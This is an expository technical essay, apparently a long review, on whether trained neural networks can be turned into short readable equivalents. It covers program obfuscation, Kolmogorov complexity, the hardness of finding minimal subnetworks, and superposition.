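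The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has found another advantage of plain weights. It built an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered network, over random inputs from the network's weights. For a given accuracy, this takes less computation than running the network on many samples. The accuracy is averaged over many choices of weights, so the algorithm may fail on some networks, possibly including an obfuscated one.

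A network that nobody can read is also not necessarily obfuscated. Boaz Barak, who worked on the original impossibility proof, notes in his survey *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* that even a ten-line program can be extremely difficult to understand. That kind of difficulty involves no cryptography, and a cleverer reader or a better tool might overcome it.

### Explanations that are only roughly right

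The theorem compares programs that agree on every input. Explanations of neural networks usually match the network only approximately, and researchers check them on typical inputs.

The Breakout networks show how much this can matter. Astra's network uses weights of 200 to 1,000 in its decisions, so its neurons always switch fully on or off, and the Python translations match it even on boards that could never occur in a game. The Breakout network that Opus 5.5 wrote uses decision weights of 3 and −3, and according to Goworek and colleagues, rules can reproduce it exactly only on boards that can occur. A player would never notice the difference, but anyone who knew an impossible board on which the network and the rules disagree could tell their obfuscated versions apart by running both on that board, so the guarantee does not cover the pair.

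No obfuscator could extend the guarantee to programs that agree on almost all inputs but not every one. For example, one program might always output 0, while another outputs 1 only for a particular 100-bit password. They differ on one input out of 2^100. Any obfuscator has to preserve what each program does, so someone who knows the password can still tell the obfuscated versions apart by entering it.

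Cryptographers have studied a different kind of approximation. Goldwasser and Rothblum show that their impossibility results still hold when the obfuscated circuit may answer any given input wrongly with a small constant probability. Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan (2015) start from an obfuscator whose output agrees with the original circuit on only slightly more than half of the inputs drawn from a certain distribution, which for a yes-or-no function is barely better than guessing. If this obfuscator is subexponentially secure, they show how to turn it into one that is correct on every input, except with negligible probability.

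In both cases the obfuscator introduces the errors. The two source programs must still agree on every input, so an approximate explanation cannot replace T in either result.

An approximate explanation can sometimes be made exact by adding a list of corrections. If T is wrong on k inputs of n bits each, the list adds roughly kn gates. This works for a few hundred exceptions. But a Breakout board has 100 cells, so there are at least 2^100 possible inputs, and a program that was wrong on 1% of them could need about 10^28 corrections. The corrected program has comparable size only if the exceptions are few or follow a compact rule.

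Another way to get exact agreement is to add a check to both N and T that outputs 0 for every board that can't occur. If N and T agree on every board that can occur, the modified programs are equivalent and the theorem applies to them. The check needs a reasonably small circuit that recognises the inputs that matter. Nobody has one for "typical text", so the method is little use for language models.

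### Readable by whom

The learner in the definition is any efficient algorithm, while interpretability researchers usually want something that a person can follow. Nobody has formally defined what a person can follow. Lipton observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that papers gave many different accounts of what makes a model interpretable, some of which did not overlap. He also questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. A limit on length would not work as a definition either, if ten lines can already be too hard to follow.

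The mismatch doesn't matter for secrets. A person with a computer can presumably do no more than some efficient algorithm can, so anything in an obfuscated network that is hidden from all efficient algorithms is also hidden from people.

Even if O(N) reveals everything that an algorithm could use, people may still be unable to read it. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, hopes in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) that an explanation of one behaviour of a language model with 175 billion parameters might need no more than 175 billion parameters. An efficient algorithm could find and use such an explanation, but no person could understand it. Christiano therefore treats finding an explanation that people can understand as a much higher bar than finding any explanation at all.

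### The method a network uses

A program's algorithm is part of its form, and equivalent programs can use different algorithms. Nappa (2026), in *Endogenous Interpretation*, gives the general rule that rewriting a program while preserving its behaviour can't remove any information needed to reproduce that behaviour, but may remove everything else. Ordinary compilers already change the order of steps, the memory layout and the intermediate values. If one network adds numbers by the clock method and another of the same size produces identical scores by the pizza method, their obfuscated versions conceal which method each network used.

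T gives the same output as N on every board, including boards that nobody has tried, but it may compute that output differently. Someone can therefore study T to learn whether N ever moves the paddle away from the ball, but they need to know N's own method if they plan to edit its weights or train it further, because the same change can affect two equivalent programs differently.

How much of N's method is kept depends on what the rewriting has to preserve, which Nappa calls the choice of observation model. If a rewritten network had to reproduce N's activations as well as its final outputs, fewer programs would qualify, and they would have more of N's method in common. A researcher who checks an explanation against the activations applies this kind of stricter standard. The usual theorem covers only outputs, so it applies to activations only if someone counts them as part of the output.

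The reason for a program's output can be obscure even when its code is easy to read. Christiano's example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which takes a number a smaller than n and checks whether a^n leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so do a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560.

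Primes and Carmichael numbers therefore pass for different reasons, and the short program for the test contains nothing that distinguishes them. Mathematicians later found tests that do, but nobody knows a mechanical way to derive one from the Fermat test. Christiano knew of no clear case where two mechanisms produce the same output and no efficient procedure can tell them apart. Even so, he thought there was only about a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable in a sense strong enough for ARC's purposes.

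### Whether training obfuscates anyway

Training might still happen to produce weights as opaque as obfuscated ones. Aaronson takes a possibility of this sort seriously because of a problem that Christiano posed and ARC described in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper tries to make precise the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason.

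In Aaronson's version, a network takes 2n bits and outputs n numbers. If the weights are random, each number is negative about half the time, so all n are negative for about one input in 2^n. That should be about 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible inputs, or roughly a thousand out of a million when n = 10. A network with no such input would be an extraordinary coincidence. Christiano conjectures that every such network has a short piece of evidence that lets a checker tell it from a random network with about 99% confidence.

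The problem makes sense only if random networks give varied outputs. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that when random networks are exponentially wider than they are deep, their outputs for different inputs become nearly independent if and only if the activation function averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU fails this condition because it is never negative, but subtracting a suitable constant from it makes the average zero.

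Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He suspects that a network with the unlikely property may typically have it "for some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". In one respect this is a stronger claim than that the network is obfuscated. If someone obfuscated a network that had a known explanation, the original network, its explanation and the obfuscator's random bits could serve as evidence for the property, since a checker could rerun the obfuscator and compare the results. Aaronson suspects that sometimes no such evidence exists. But his suspicion concerns networks that have a property by coincidence, and training does not find networks by chance.

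Another problem in the same talk, from Eric Neyman of ARC, is whether a short digest of the training process could be as useful to an interpreter as the full record. Here training is a function f that turns a long string x, the data and random choices, into a short string f(x), the model. Aaronson's example is f(x) = b^x mod M, where M is the product of two large primes p and q. Anyone who has x can also compute c^x mod M for any other c. The remainder of x after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) would be a short digest that is enough for this, but nobody knows how to compute it without factoring M.

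Exponentiation is not designed to hide anything, but its output conceals facts that are easy to compute from its input. This weakens any argument that training must leave a network's structure visible because training is not designed to hide it. However, gradient descent, the usual training method, may be nothing like exponentiation.

Quintin Pope argues in *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* (2021) that capable systems can be fairly interpretable without anyone aiming for it, and that deliberate effort should do better. He points out that evolution didn't select brains for interpretability. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found regions of the rat brain where an electric current acts as a reward, and later researchers found similar regions in every vertebrate they tested. One reader replied that finding clues about a system is different from understanding it from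 top to bottom, and expected attempts at the second to stall. The rat experiments do look like clues, because they located a signal without explaining how the brain computes it.

Christiano offers a reason specific to training. Training changes a network in small steps, so someone who had an explanation of the network at one step might need to change it only slightly for the next. Finding explanations would then take no more computation than finding and running the network.

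He admits that the simplest version of this fails. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining some regularity in it might require a particular pattern of 250 cells. In such cases, he hopes that searching for the pattern would take no more computation than the simulation in which it turns up by chance. He thinks the general claim is plausible but has no proof.

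Training differs from obfuscation in that a company that trains a network can keep every intermediate version, whereas an obfuscator is secure only if the reader lacks the original program and the obfuscator's random choices. Jain, Lin and Sahai also recount that cryptographers needed decades to find a method for obfuscating programs, and it would be surprising if gradient descent had produced one by accident.

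However, a network can be unreadable in practice while falling far short of a cryptographic standard of obfuscation. And even if gradient descent obscures nothing, a compact T may not exist.

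## Whether a short readable equivalent must exist

Part of the answer comes from mathematics alone. There are far more functions than short programs, so most functions have no short program, readable or not.

### Most functions have no short program

A function that takes n bits and answers yes or no has 2^n possible inputs, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. For 20 input bits, the complete list of answers is 1,048,576 bits long. There are only 2^k programs of exactly k bits, and each computes at most one function. Even counting programs of every length, fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its list of answers.

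A function need not have a small circuit. Kramer and van Leeuwen (1984) recall two classic theorems in *The VLSI Complexity of Boolean Functions*. Lupanov proved that about 2^n/n gates are enough for any function of n bits, and Shannon proved that some functions need that many. The textbook chapter *Logic Circuits* adds that most functions need circuits of exponential size. With 100 input bits, 2^n/n is about 10^28 gates.

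A trained network can't compute a function that has no short program, because the network is itself a short program. The 20,486 weights of Astra's Breakout network take up about 656,000 bits at 32 bits each, while a table of the network's answers would have at least 2^100 entries. Only a tiny fraction of all functions fit in a network of this size, and the count over all functions gives no information about that fraction.

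The same counting argument applies within the minority. There are about 2^656,000 ways to set the weights. If most of them compute different functions, most of those functions have no program much shorter than the weights. Some settings certainly compute the same function, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the output. But two layers of 32 neurons have only about 2^235 orderings, so accounting for them would shorten the description by only about 235 bits out of 656,000.

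So a network with random weights probably has no compact equivalent. But training doesn't choose weights at random, and neither did Astra, whose network follows a rule that fits into a short Python program. The counting argument shows that a compact T is not guaranteed, but it can't show that any particular trained network lacks one.

### The shortest program for a model

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because one line of code prints it. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that prints it.

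The choice of programming language hardly affects K(f), as long as the language is general enough to run any program. Someone who switches from Python to another such language can put a Python interpreter in front of the old program, so K(f) grows by at most the length of the interpreter. K(f) differs from the size of the smallest circuit because it puts no limit on running time, so the shortest program may be far too slow to use.

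In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) uses this measure to set a limit on explanations, which he defines as simpler functions that approximate the model. He proves that any explanation with complexity significantly below K(f) gives a different output from the model on at least one input.

This is correct but follows almost directly from the definitions. An explanation that is always correct computes the same function as the model, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for that function. The proof doesn't involve neural networks or what people can understand.

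Rao concludes that no representation simpler than a model can explain it perfectly. This holds only if "the model" means the shortest program that computes its function f, whose length is K(f). As Rao notes, a network's weights set an upper limit on K(f) of roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, plus the length of a description of the architecture. K(f) may be much lower, so the theorem does not rule out an exact explanation a thousand times shorter than the weights.

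No algorithm computes K(f) for every f, so we can't always calculate it to find out whether a short program exists. Finding one proves that K(f) is small, but failing to find one doesn't prove that K(f) is large.

Rao also argues that no system of regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. This argument needs the further premise that some capable models have no short program. A counting argument shows that functions without short programs exist, but not that useful models are among them.

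### Length and error

An explanation can be shorter if some error is allowed. Rao defines ε(k) as the smallest error that any program of at most k bits can achieve. This error never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero when k = K(f).

How the error falls as an explanation gets longer depends on how one measures it. If only the worst case counts, a single wrong answer gives an explanation with yes-or-no outputs the maximum error. An explanation slightly shorter than K(f) might fail on only one input out of 2^100 and still get the worst score.

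Average error is more informative, but it weakens the theorem. Rao extends his result to average error, though this extension fails if some inputs never occur. A program can then be wrong on those inputs without raising its average error, and may be shorter than K(f). The rules that match Opus 5.5's Breakout network on every board that can occur in a game have zero average error, although they are not equivalent to the network.

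Random functions need the longest programs for a given accuracy. Rao's calculation supports the claim that a program up to about 18% of the length of the full list of answers gets at least a quarter of a random function's inputs wrong. For a random function with 20-bit inputs, a program therefore needs roughly 189,000 bits before it can be right on more than three-quarters of them. Rao states the claim for any program even slightly shorter than the list, which can't be right. A program could store 60% of the list and give the more common of the two answers everywhere else, and it would be wrong on at most 20% of inputs.

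For smooth functions, whose outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points, Rao gives an upper limit on the length by dividing the input space into small cells and storing one output value for each. With L = 1, variables between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of 0.1, a function of two variables requires an 8-by-8 grid of 64 cells. A function of ten variables requires 16^10 cells, about a trillion, and halving the allowed error multiplies that number by 1,024.

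Some smooth functions need descriptions that grow this quickly. Rao also states a lower limit on description length for every smooth function, but a function that always outputs zero is a counterexample, since a tiny program computes it exactly. A weighted sum of ten inputs needs only ten weights and a constant. A network with many inputs may need a long explanation, depending on the function it has learned.

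### Size depends on the language

Many proposals for readable models restrict the language, for example to rule lists or decision diagrams. The interpreter argument doesn't apply to such languages because they can't run arbitrary programs, so the same function can be far larger in one language than in another.

The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1. For 20 bits, it can be written as an OR of ANDs, which is a list of rules that each require certain bits to have certain values. The output is 1 if any rule matches. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so a rule that did not specify a bit would match some inputs with even parity. Every rule must therefore specify all 20 bits, which means it matches only one input. Half of the 2^20 inputs have odd parity, so the list needs 2^19 = 524,288 rules.

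A neural network can do the same job with 20 hidden threshold units. Unit 1 fires if at least one bit is 1, unit 2 if at least two bits are 1, and so on. The output neuron adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. If seven bits are 1, units 1 to 7 fire and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If eight are 1, the total is 0.

An ordered decision diagram is also small, because it only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* gives its size as 2n + 1 nodes for n bits, or 41 for 20 bits. One English sentence can also describe the function.

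Even the order of the tests can affect a diagram's size. One of Bryant's examples is a function that checks whether at least one pair of bits has both bits equal to 1. For 20 pairs, a diagram that tests the two bits of each pair one after the other has 42 nodes. A diagram that tests the first bit of every pair before any second bit has 2,097,152 nodes, because it has to distinguish every combination of the 20 first bits.

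Bryant proved that the diagram for at least one bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes, whatever the order of the tests. That is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but he suspected that the true minimum was far higher. In his experiments, some output bits needed more than 100,000 nodes when the numbers were longer than 10 bits. *Upper and lower bounds on the OBDD-width of a special integer multiplication* (Qin, 2026) gives the best lower bound for the middle bit as 2^(n/2)/61, which Woelfel proved in 2005. For 64-bit numbers, that is about 70 million nodes.

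Multiplication has a compact readable form, the method taught in school. Written as a general circuit for n-bit numbers, it takes about n² AND gates and a similar number of small adders, or roughly 25,000 gates for 64-bit numbers. Someone who searched only among decision diagrams would wrongly conclude that no such form exists.

Similarly, even if researchers show that a trained network has no short rule list or small decision tree, it may still have a short description in a language they haven't tried. Ruling out a short description in any language is much harder. Proving that some problem in NP needs general circuits of more than polynomial size would also prove that P ≠ NP, which remains an open question.

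Bryant's experience also suggests some caution about the counting argument. Most functions need exponentially large diagrams, but he found that most functions engineers used did not, and that multiplication was the main exception in digital logic design.

### Short is not the same as readable

Researchers often use size as a stand-in for readability. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that, by common convention, smaller task subnetworks are considered easier to interpret. Rao builds this assumption into his definitions by counting a function as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some threshold.

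Kolmogorov complexity can't capture what makes code readable, because it is a property of the function and is therefore the same for all equivalent programs. The network N, its obfuscated version O(N) and a clear Python program T that matches N exactly all have the same Kolmogorov complexity, but a person can follow only T.

The shortest program equivalent to a network may also be the least helpful for understanding it. Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to do addition. One line of code can generate every sum in the task. A training script of perhaps a few hundred lines, with its random choices fixed in advance, would produce the same weights every time and could then run the network. That script is an exact and fairly short equivalent of the network, but nobody could tell from reading it whether the network uses the clock method or the pizza method.

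Extreme compression tends to make code harder to follow. A program of minimal length has no redundancy, so it may reuse one piece of code for several unrelated purposes and store intermediate values in whatever form saves a few bits. Writing separate code for each purpose would make the program clearer but longer.

Long programs can be easy to follow, at least in part. Anyone can check a single answer against the list of 524,288 parity rules by finding the rule that matches. But a reader could study the list for weeks without noticing that it computes parity. Whether such a program counts as readable depends on whether the reader wants to follow one output or understand the whole function.

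Size still matters, because nobody can read a trillion lines, however clear each one is. A readable equivalent has to be short enough to read and organised so that people can follow it. The theorems about length cover only the first requirement.

### The cost of finding a small equivalent

Even if a compact T exists, someone has to find it and confirm that it matches N. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) shows that checking whether two ReLU networks are equivalent takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer. With two or more, the problem is co-NP-complete, as it is for logical formulas. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking whether two networks agree within a tolerance is also co-NP-complete.

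Finding the smallest network is also hard. Lee (2026) proves in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-hard to compute the minimum number of neurons a two-hidden-layer network needs to match a given network within a set tolerance, even when the input is a single number.

The proof turns a 3-CNF formula into a network that reads the binary digits of a number x between 0 and 1 as values for the formula's variables. If some values satisfy the formula, the network outputs 1 on a narrow interval of x that encodes them, and any network that matches it closely enough needs at least three hidden neurons. If no values satisfy the formula, the output is so close to zero everywhere that a network with no hidden neurons matches it closely enough. A fast procedure for finding the minimum number of hidden neurons could therefore distinguish satisfiable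 formulas from unsatisfiable ones.

This only works if the tolerance is tiny, about one part in 17 million for a formula with 20 variables. With a looser tolerance, a researcher could often ignore the interval. Some networks in the proof are also hard to simplify even though they have very simple descriptions. If the formula is unsatisfiable, "the output is practically zero" is a complete explanation within the tolerance, and the only difficulty is being sure that it's true.

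Interpretability researchers more often look for a task subnetwork, the part of a network that suffices for one task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse this search in multilayer perceptrons. The goal is to find at most u neurons that give the same output as the full network when all the others are removed.

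Finding the smallest subnetwork that matches the full network on one given input is NP-complete. If the subnetwork has to match on every input, the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because even checking one candidate means searching through the inputs for one where it gives a wrong answer. Neither limiting the network's depth nor accepting a subnetwork that is only close to the smallest makes the search tractable.

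Adolfi and colleagues do find an easier goal, which they call a quasi-minimal subnetwork. It reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. The full network reproduces the output. If the empty network doesn't, then removing neurons one by one in a fixed order must at some point break the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the resulting subnetwork may also contain any number of useless neurons.

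Removing neurons one at a time until any further removal would break the behaviour gives a smaller network, but the search can stop before it reaches the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six nodes whose outputs the network combines by XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The whole network returns the input x2. One node outputs x2, and two others both output x1, so they cancel each other. If the search arrives at these three nodes, it can't remove any one of them without changing the answer, although removing the cancelling pair together would leave a single node that still outputs x2.

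### What hardness leaves open for trained networks

If a problem is NP-hard, no efficient procedure solves every instance of it unless P = NP. Most instances, or all the ones that arise in practice, may still be easy. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the single-input version of their problem into a satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often work well in practice.

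Experiments by Hadad and colleagues give some encouragement for small image classifiers. The researchers used a program that can prove statements about a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. For handwritten digits, the subnetworks certified by this program averaged about 16 neurons, compared with 13 for subnetworks tested only on samples. The certified subnetworks stayed within the allowed error throughout a small neighbourhood of the chosen images, while only 19% of those tested on samples did. In some runs, the researchers could also calculate a lower limit on the subnetwork's size, and the subnetwork met it exactly.

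With certificates, each subnetwork for the digits took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second. The certificates also cover only small neighbourhoods of particular images, a much weaker requirement than agreement on every input.

Known structure can make even the stronger requirement manageable. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) considers whether a program could ignore one of its inputs without ever changing its decision. Checking this is co-NP-complete for a program given as a circuit. But Simas also examines a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs with the same prediction. A set of blocks is unnecessary if no two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks, so one can test this by comparing boxes instead of going through the 4.3 billion possible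 images.

On 510 test images, 11 of the 16 blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but the classifier needed 15 to do so over all possible images. A researcher who relied on the test images would have found a simpler explanation that was wrong. Checking all possible images was practical only because of the tree's structure.

Trained networks might have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current search methods often give inconsistent results or find subnetworks that stop matching the full network on new inputs. That evidence is fairly weak, since these failures could be due to the methods rather than the networks.

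Their theorems also cover only subnetworks made from the neurons a network already has. In a network with superposition, the smallest subnetwork for a task may still be hard to read, and the readable equivalent may be a larger network in which features no longer share neurons.

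## Whether undoing superposition makes a network larger

Best-possible obfuscation compares a program only with equivalent programs of comparable size, so it matters whether undoing superposition makes a network polynomially or exponentially larger. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes superposition as the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger, untangled, sparse one. The increase in size depends on whether the dense network only stores features or also computes with them.

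### How a layer holds more features than neurons

A layer of n neurons produces n numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. A network can represent each feature as a direction in this space. When several features are active, the point is the sum of their directions, each scaled by the feature's strength. A later layer reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's direction.

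If all the directions are at right angles to each other, no feature affects the reading of another, but n dimensions have room for only n such directions. If three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, a feature of strength 1 along one of them adds −0.5 to the readings of the other two, an unwanted contribution called interference.

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the limit. For F features in d dimensions, with each feature's own reading scaled to be correct, the average squared interference between two features is at least

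(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For three directions in a plane this is 1/4, the square of −0.5. For a million features in 20,000 dimensions it is about 0.00005, so a typical overlap is about 0.007. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions come within 0.05% of the limit, so the directions don't need careful arrangement.

Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. If ten of the million features are active, their combined interference with another feature is typically about 0.02, which is negligible. If half a million are active, it is about 5, which is large enough to hide any feature of strength 1. Superposition therefore requires features to be sparse, with only a few active on any one input.

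*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022) showed that training can find such arrangements. Its small networks compress a list of feature strengths x into a shorter list h = Wx, and training adjusts W and b so that ReLU(Wᵀh + b) approximates x. When the features were sparse, the networks represented more features than h had entries. In some networks, five features shared two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

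ReLU helps by removing negative interference. Suppose a network stores two features, with strengths a and b, in the single number h = a − b, and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If a is 0.7 and b is 0, the readings are 0.7 and 0, which are both right. If b is 0.5 instead, the readings are 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong. The method therefore works better the less often both features are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the method's share of unexplained variation shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser, while any purely linear reading leaves at least half unexplained.

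### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network receives a first name and a last name, each from a list of eight, and computes whether they belong to the same famous athlete. An unpacked network has one neuron per athlete, which computes ReLU(first + last − 1). The result is 1 if both of the athlete's names are present and 0 otherwise.

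A packed network, in which athletes share neurons, needs only six neurons. Four athletes share each neuron, and each athlete has a different set of three. Babe Ruth has neurons 1, 2 and 3, and Peyton Manning has 1, 3 and 5. A neuron fires when the input contains a first name and a last name belonging to any of its athletes, and the network outputs "famous" if three neurons fire. "Peyton Manning" activates all three of his neurons, while "Peyton Ruth" activates only 1 and 3. For 64 athletes, 12 neurons are enough.

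The packed network uses fewer neurons but more connections than the unpacked one. Each of the 16 names feeds three neurons, so the packed network needs 48 incoming weights, while the unpacked network needs 16. With 64 athletes, the packed network needs 768 and the unpacked network needs 128.

The two networks agree on all 64 combinations of one first name and one last name, but they are not equivalent. Michael Jordan is assigned neurons 4, 5 and 6, so if "Babe" and "Michael" are both present, every neuron receives input from a first name. Adding "Manning" then activates neurons 1, 3 and 5, and the packed network outputs "famous". The unpacked network does not, because neither Babe Manning nor Michael Manning is on the list.

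### Bounds for pairwise ANDs

Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies the minimum number of neurons such a network needs. In their main task, a network receives m on-off inputs, at most two of which are on at a time, and must produce m′ outputs, each the AND of a particular pair of inputs.

Their construction gives each AND a code, which is a random set of neurons. The network routes both inputs of the pair to every neuron in the code. Each of these neurons subtracts 1 from the sum, so it should fire only if both inputs are on. Codes overlap, so a few neurons also fire for the wrong pairs. The network then averages over each code and rounds away the small errors that remain. (Inputs that take part in more than m′^(1/4) of the ANDs, about 32 when m′ is a million, would cause too much interference and need different treatment.)

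The whole network needs on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and m′ · log² m′ parameters. Its outputs are exact for the permitted inputs, so errors don't build up when layers are stacked.

The construction starts from large matrices with a row or column for every feature. The designer multiplies these together to get the small matrices that the final network uses. The large matrices show which neurons help compute each AND, but someone who has only the small matrices must factor them to find this out.

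Adler and Shavit also prove that no network of this kind can be much smaller. Suppose one architecture must be able to output the ANDs of a fixed list of m′ pairs of inputs in any order, depending only on its parameters. There are m′! possible orders, which two people, Alice and Bob, number in advance. Alice can then send Bob a number by sending him the parameters for the matching order. Bob switches on one pair of inputs at a time and sees which output turns on, which tells him the order and therefore the number. The parameters must be able to carry m′! different messages, so for almost all orders they take at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows like m′ log m′.

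The proof still works if the network is wrong on a fixed share of these test inputs, below one half, because Alice then uses only orders that differ from one another in enough places for Bob to identify the right one. A layer connecting n neurons to n neurons has n² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′).

Representing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. If only a few of m′ features are active at once, on the order of log m′ neurons can record which ones. A layer of n neurons could therefore represent exponentially many features, and giving each its own neuron would make the network enormous. But for tasks like this one, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, so a network with one neuron for each computed feature is still of comparable size.

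The bound applies to an architecture that can handle every task in the family, but particular tasks can have much shorter descriptions. For example, one line of code can pair input 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, for a list of any length.

### A million ANDs

Suppose a network has to compute a million ANDs of a million inputs. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Ignoring constants, the packed network needs at least √(20 million), or about 4,500, neurons, and the construction uses 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 neurons. The unpacked network has a million neurons, each with two incoming weights of 1.

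| | Packed network | Unpacked network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 4,500 to 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Weights | 20 million to 400 million | 2 million |
| Bits to write it down | 39 million to 400 million | 40 million |

An unpacked neuron can be described by naming its two inputs, which takes 20 bits each, so a million neurons take 40 million bits. This is almost the minimum. There are about 5 × 10^11 possible pairs of inputs, so an ordered list of a million pairs takes about 39 million bits, and almost no such list has a shorter description of any kind. The 400 million bits allow one bit for each parameter in the construction.

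For this task, superposition reduces the number of neurons but not the description length. The unpacked network is smaller when measured in gates. It is a circuit of one million AND gates, while the packed network has to process at least 20 million weights. The packed network also needs extra circuitry to convert plain features into coded ones at its input and back at its output.

Saving neurons is still worthwhile because a standard layer stores a weight for every possible connection, even those the network doesn't use. With a million inputs and a million neurons, the layer would have 10^12 weights, nearly all of them zero. Superposition replaces that matrix with a small, dense one.

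These figures illustrate one class of tasks, and others can behave differently. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that makes the ANDs of all pairs of m inputs available at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are on. A later layer reads the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs. The number of neurons grows as a power of log m, while an unpacked network needs about m²/2 neurons.

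Here superposition also saves connections, at least until later layers add separate weights for each AND they read. The unpacked network is still only polynomially larger, and "take the AND of every pair" describes it completely. The saving also requires a very large m. Shi and colleagues point out that the formula for the number of neurons contains log⁸ m, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

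### When many features are active

The unpacked network for the million ANDs is correct for every combination of inputs, because each neuron depends on only two of them. The packed network is correct only when few inputs are on. Adler and Shavit can extend their construction from two active inputs to v, but this multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2^v · log m. For ten active inputs out of a million, that factor is about 200,000, which would make the packed network far larger than the unpacked one.

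Some restriction of this kind may be unavoidable. Adler and Shavit credit Ryan Williams with observing that a single layer that computed these ANDs on all inputs, with somewhat fewer neurons than outputs, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture. Under this unproved conjecture, finding two sets with nothing in common in a large collection takes about as long as comparing every pair.

Because the packed and unpacked networks disagree on some inputs, the obfuscation guarantee does not cover them. Anyone could tell their obfuscated versions apart by switching on many inputs at once. This is easy to fix for the million ANDs. A circuit can count the active inputs and force every output to zero if there are more than two, which needs a few gates per input. With this check added to both, the networks agree on every input.

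In a language model, the features that must be sparse are inside the network. Researchers do not know how many there are, let alone how many can be active together, so they cannot yet write such a check.

### Whether training finds these methods

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The evidence is mixed, and most of it comes from very small networks.

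In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained networks on Boolean formulas such as "(x3 AND x6) OR (x2 AND x4)". The networks developed codes like those in the theoretical construction. For several networks, the researchers worked out the whole computation from the pattern of positive, negative and zero weights, without running the network. When a formula was too large for the codes to fit, accuracy broke down, and the networks didn't seem to have another method.

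Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026) describes a task closer to the last step of a language model. The network receives a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width and must spread probability evenly over them. It learned to give each token a code and to favour every token whose whole code is active. Occasionally the codes of the input tokens together cover another token's code, and the network includes that token by mistake. An unpacked network would not make this error, so the two networks would again differ on some inputs.

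Other networks learned different solutions. *Two Handcrafted Models* also trained a six-neuron network on the athletes. Some of its neurons shared athletes, as in the handmade version, but others used scores. Each first name gets a number and the matching last name gets its negative, so only correct pairs add up to zero. Two neurons can detect correct pairs this way for any number of athletes, as long as no name appears twice, but they don't identify the athlete. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), networks trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs learned dense circuits, whereas theoretical constructions generally use sparse weights.

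The longest-running dispute concerns a network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, which has 50 neurons and must output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of the outputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested superposition.

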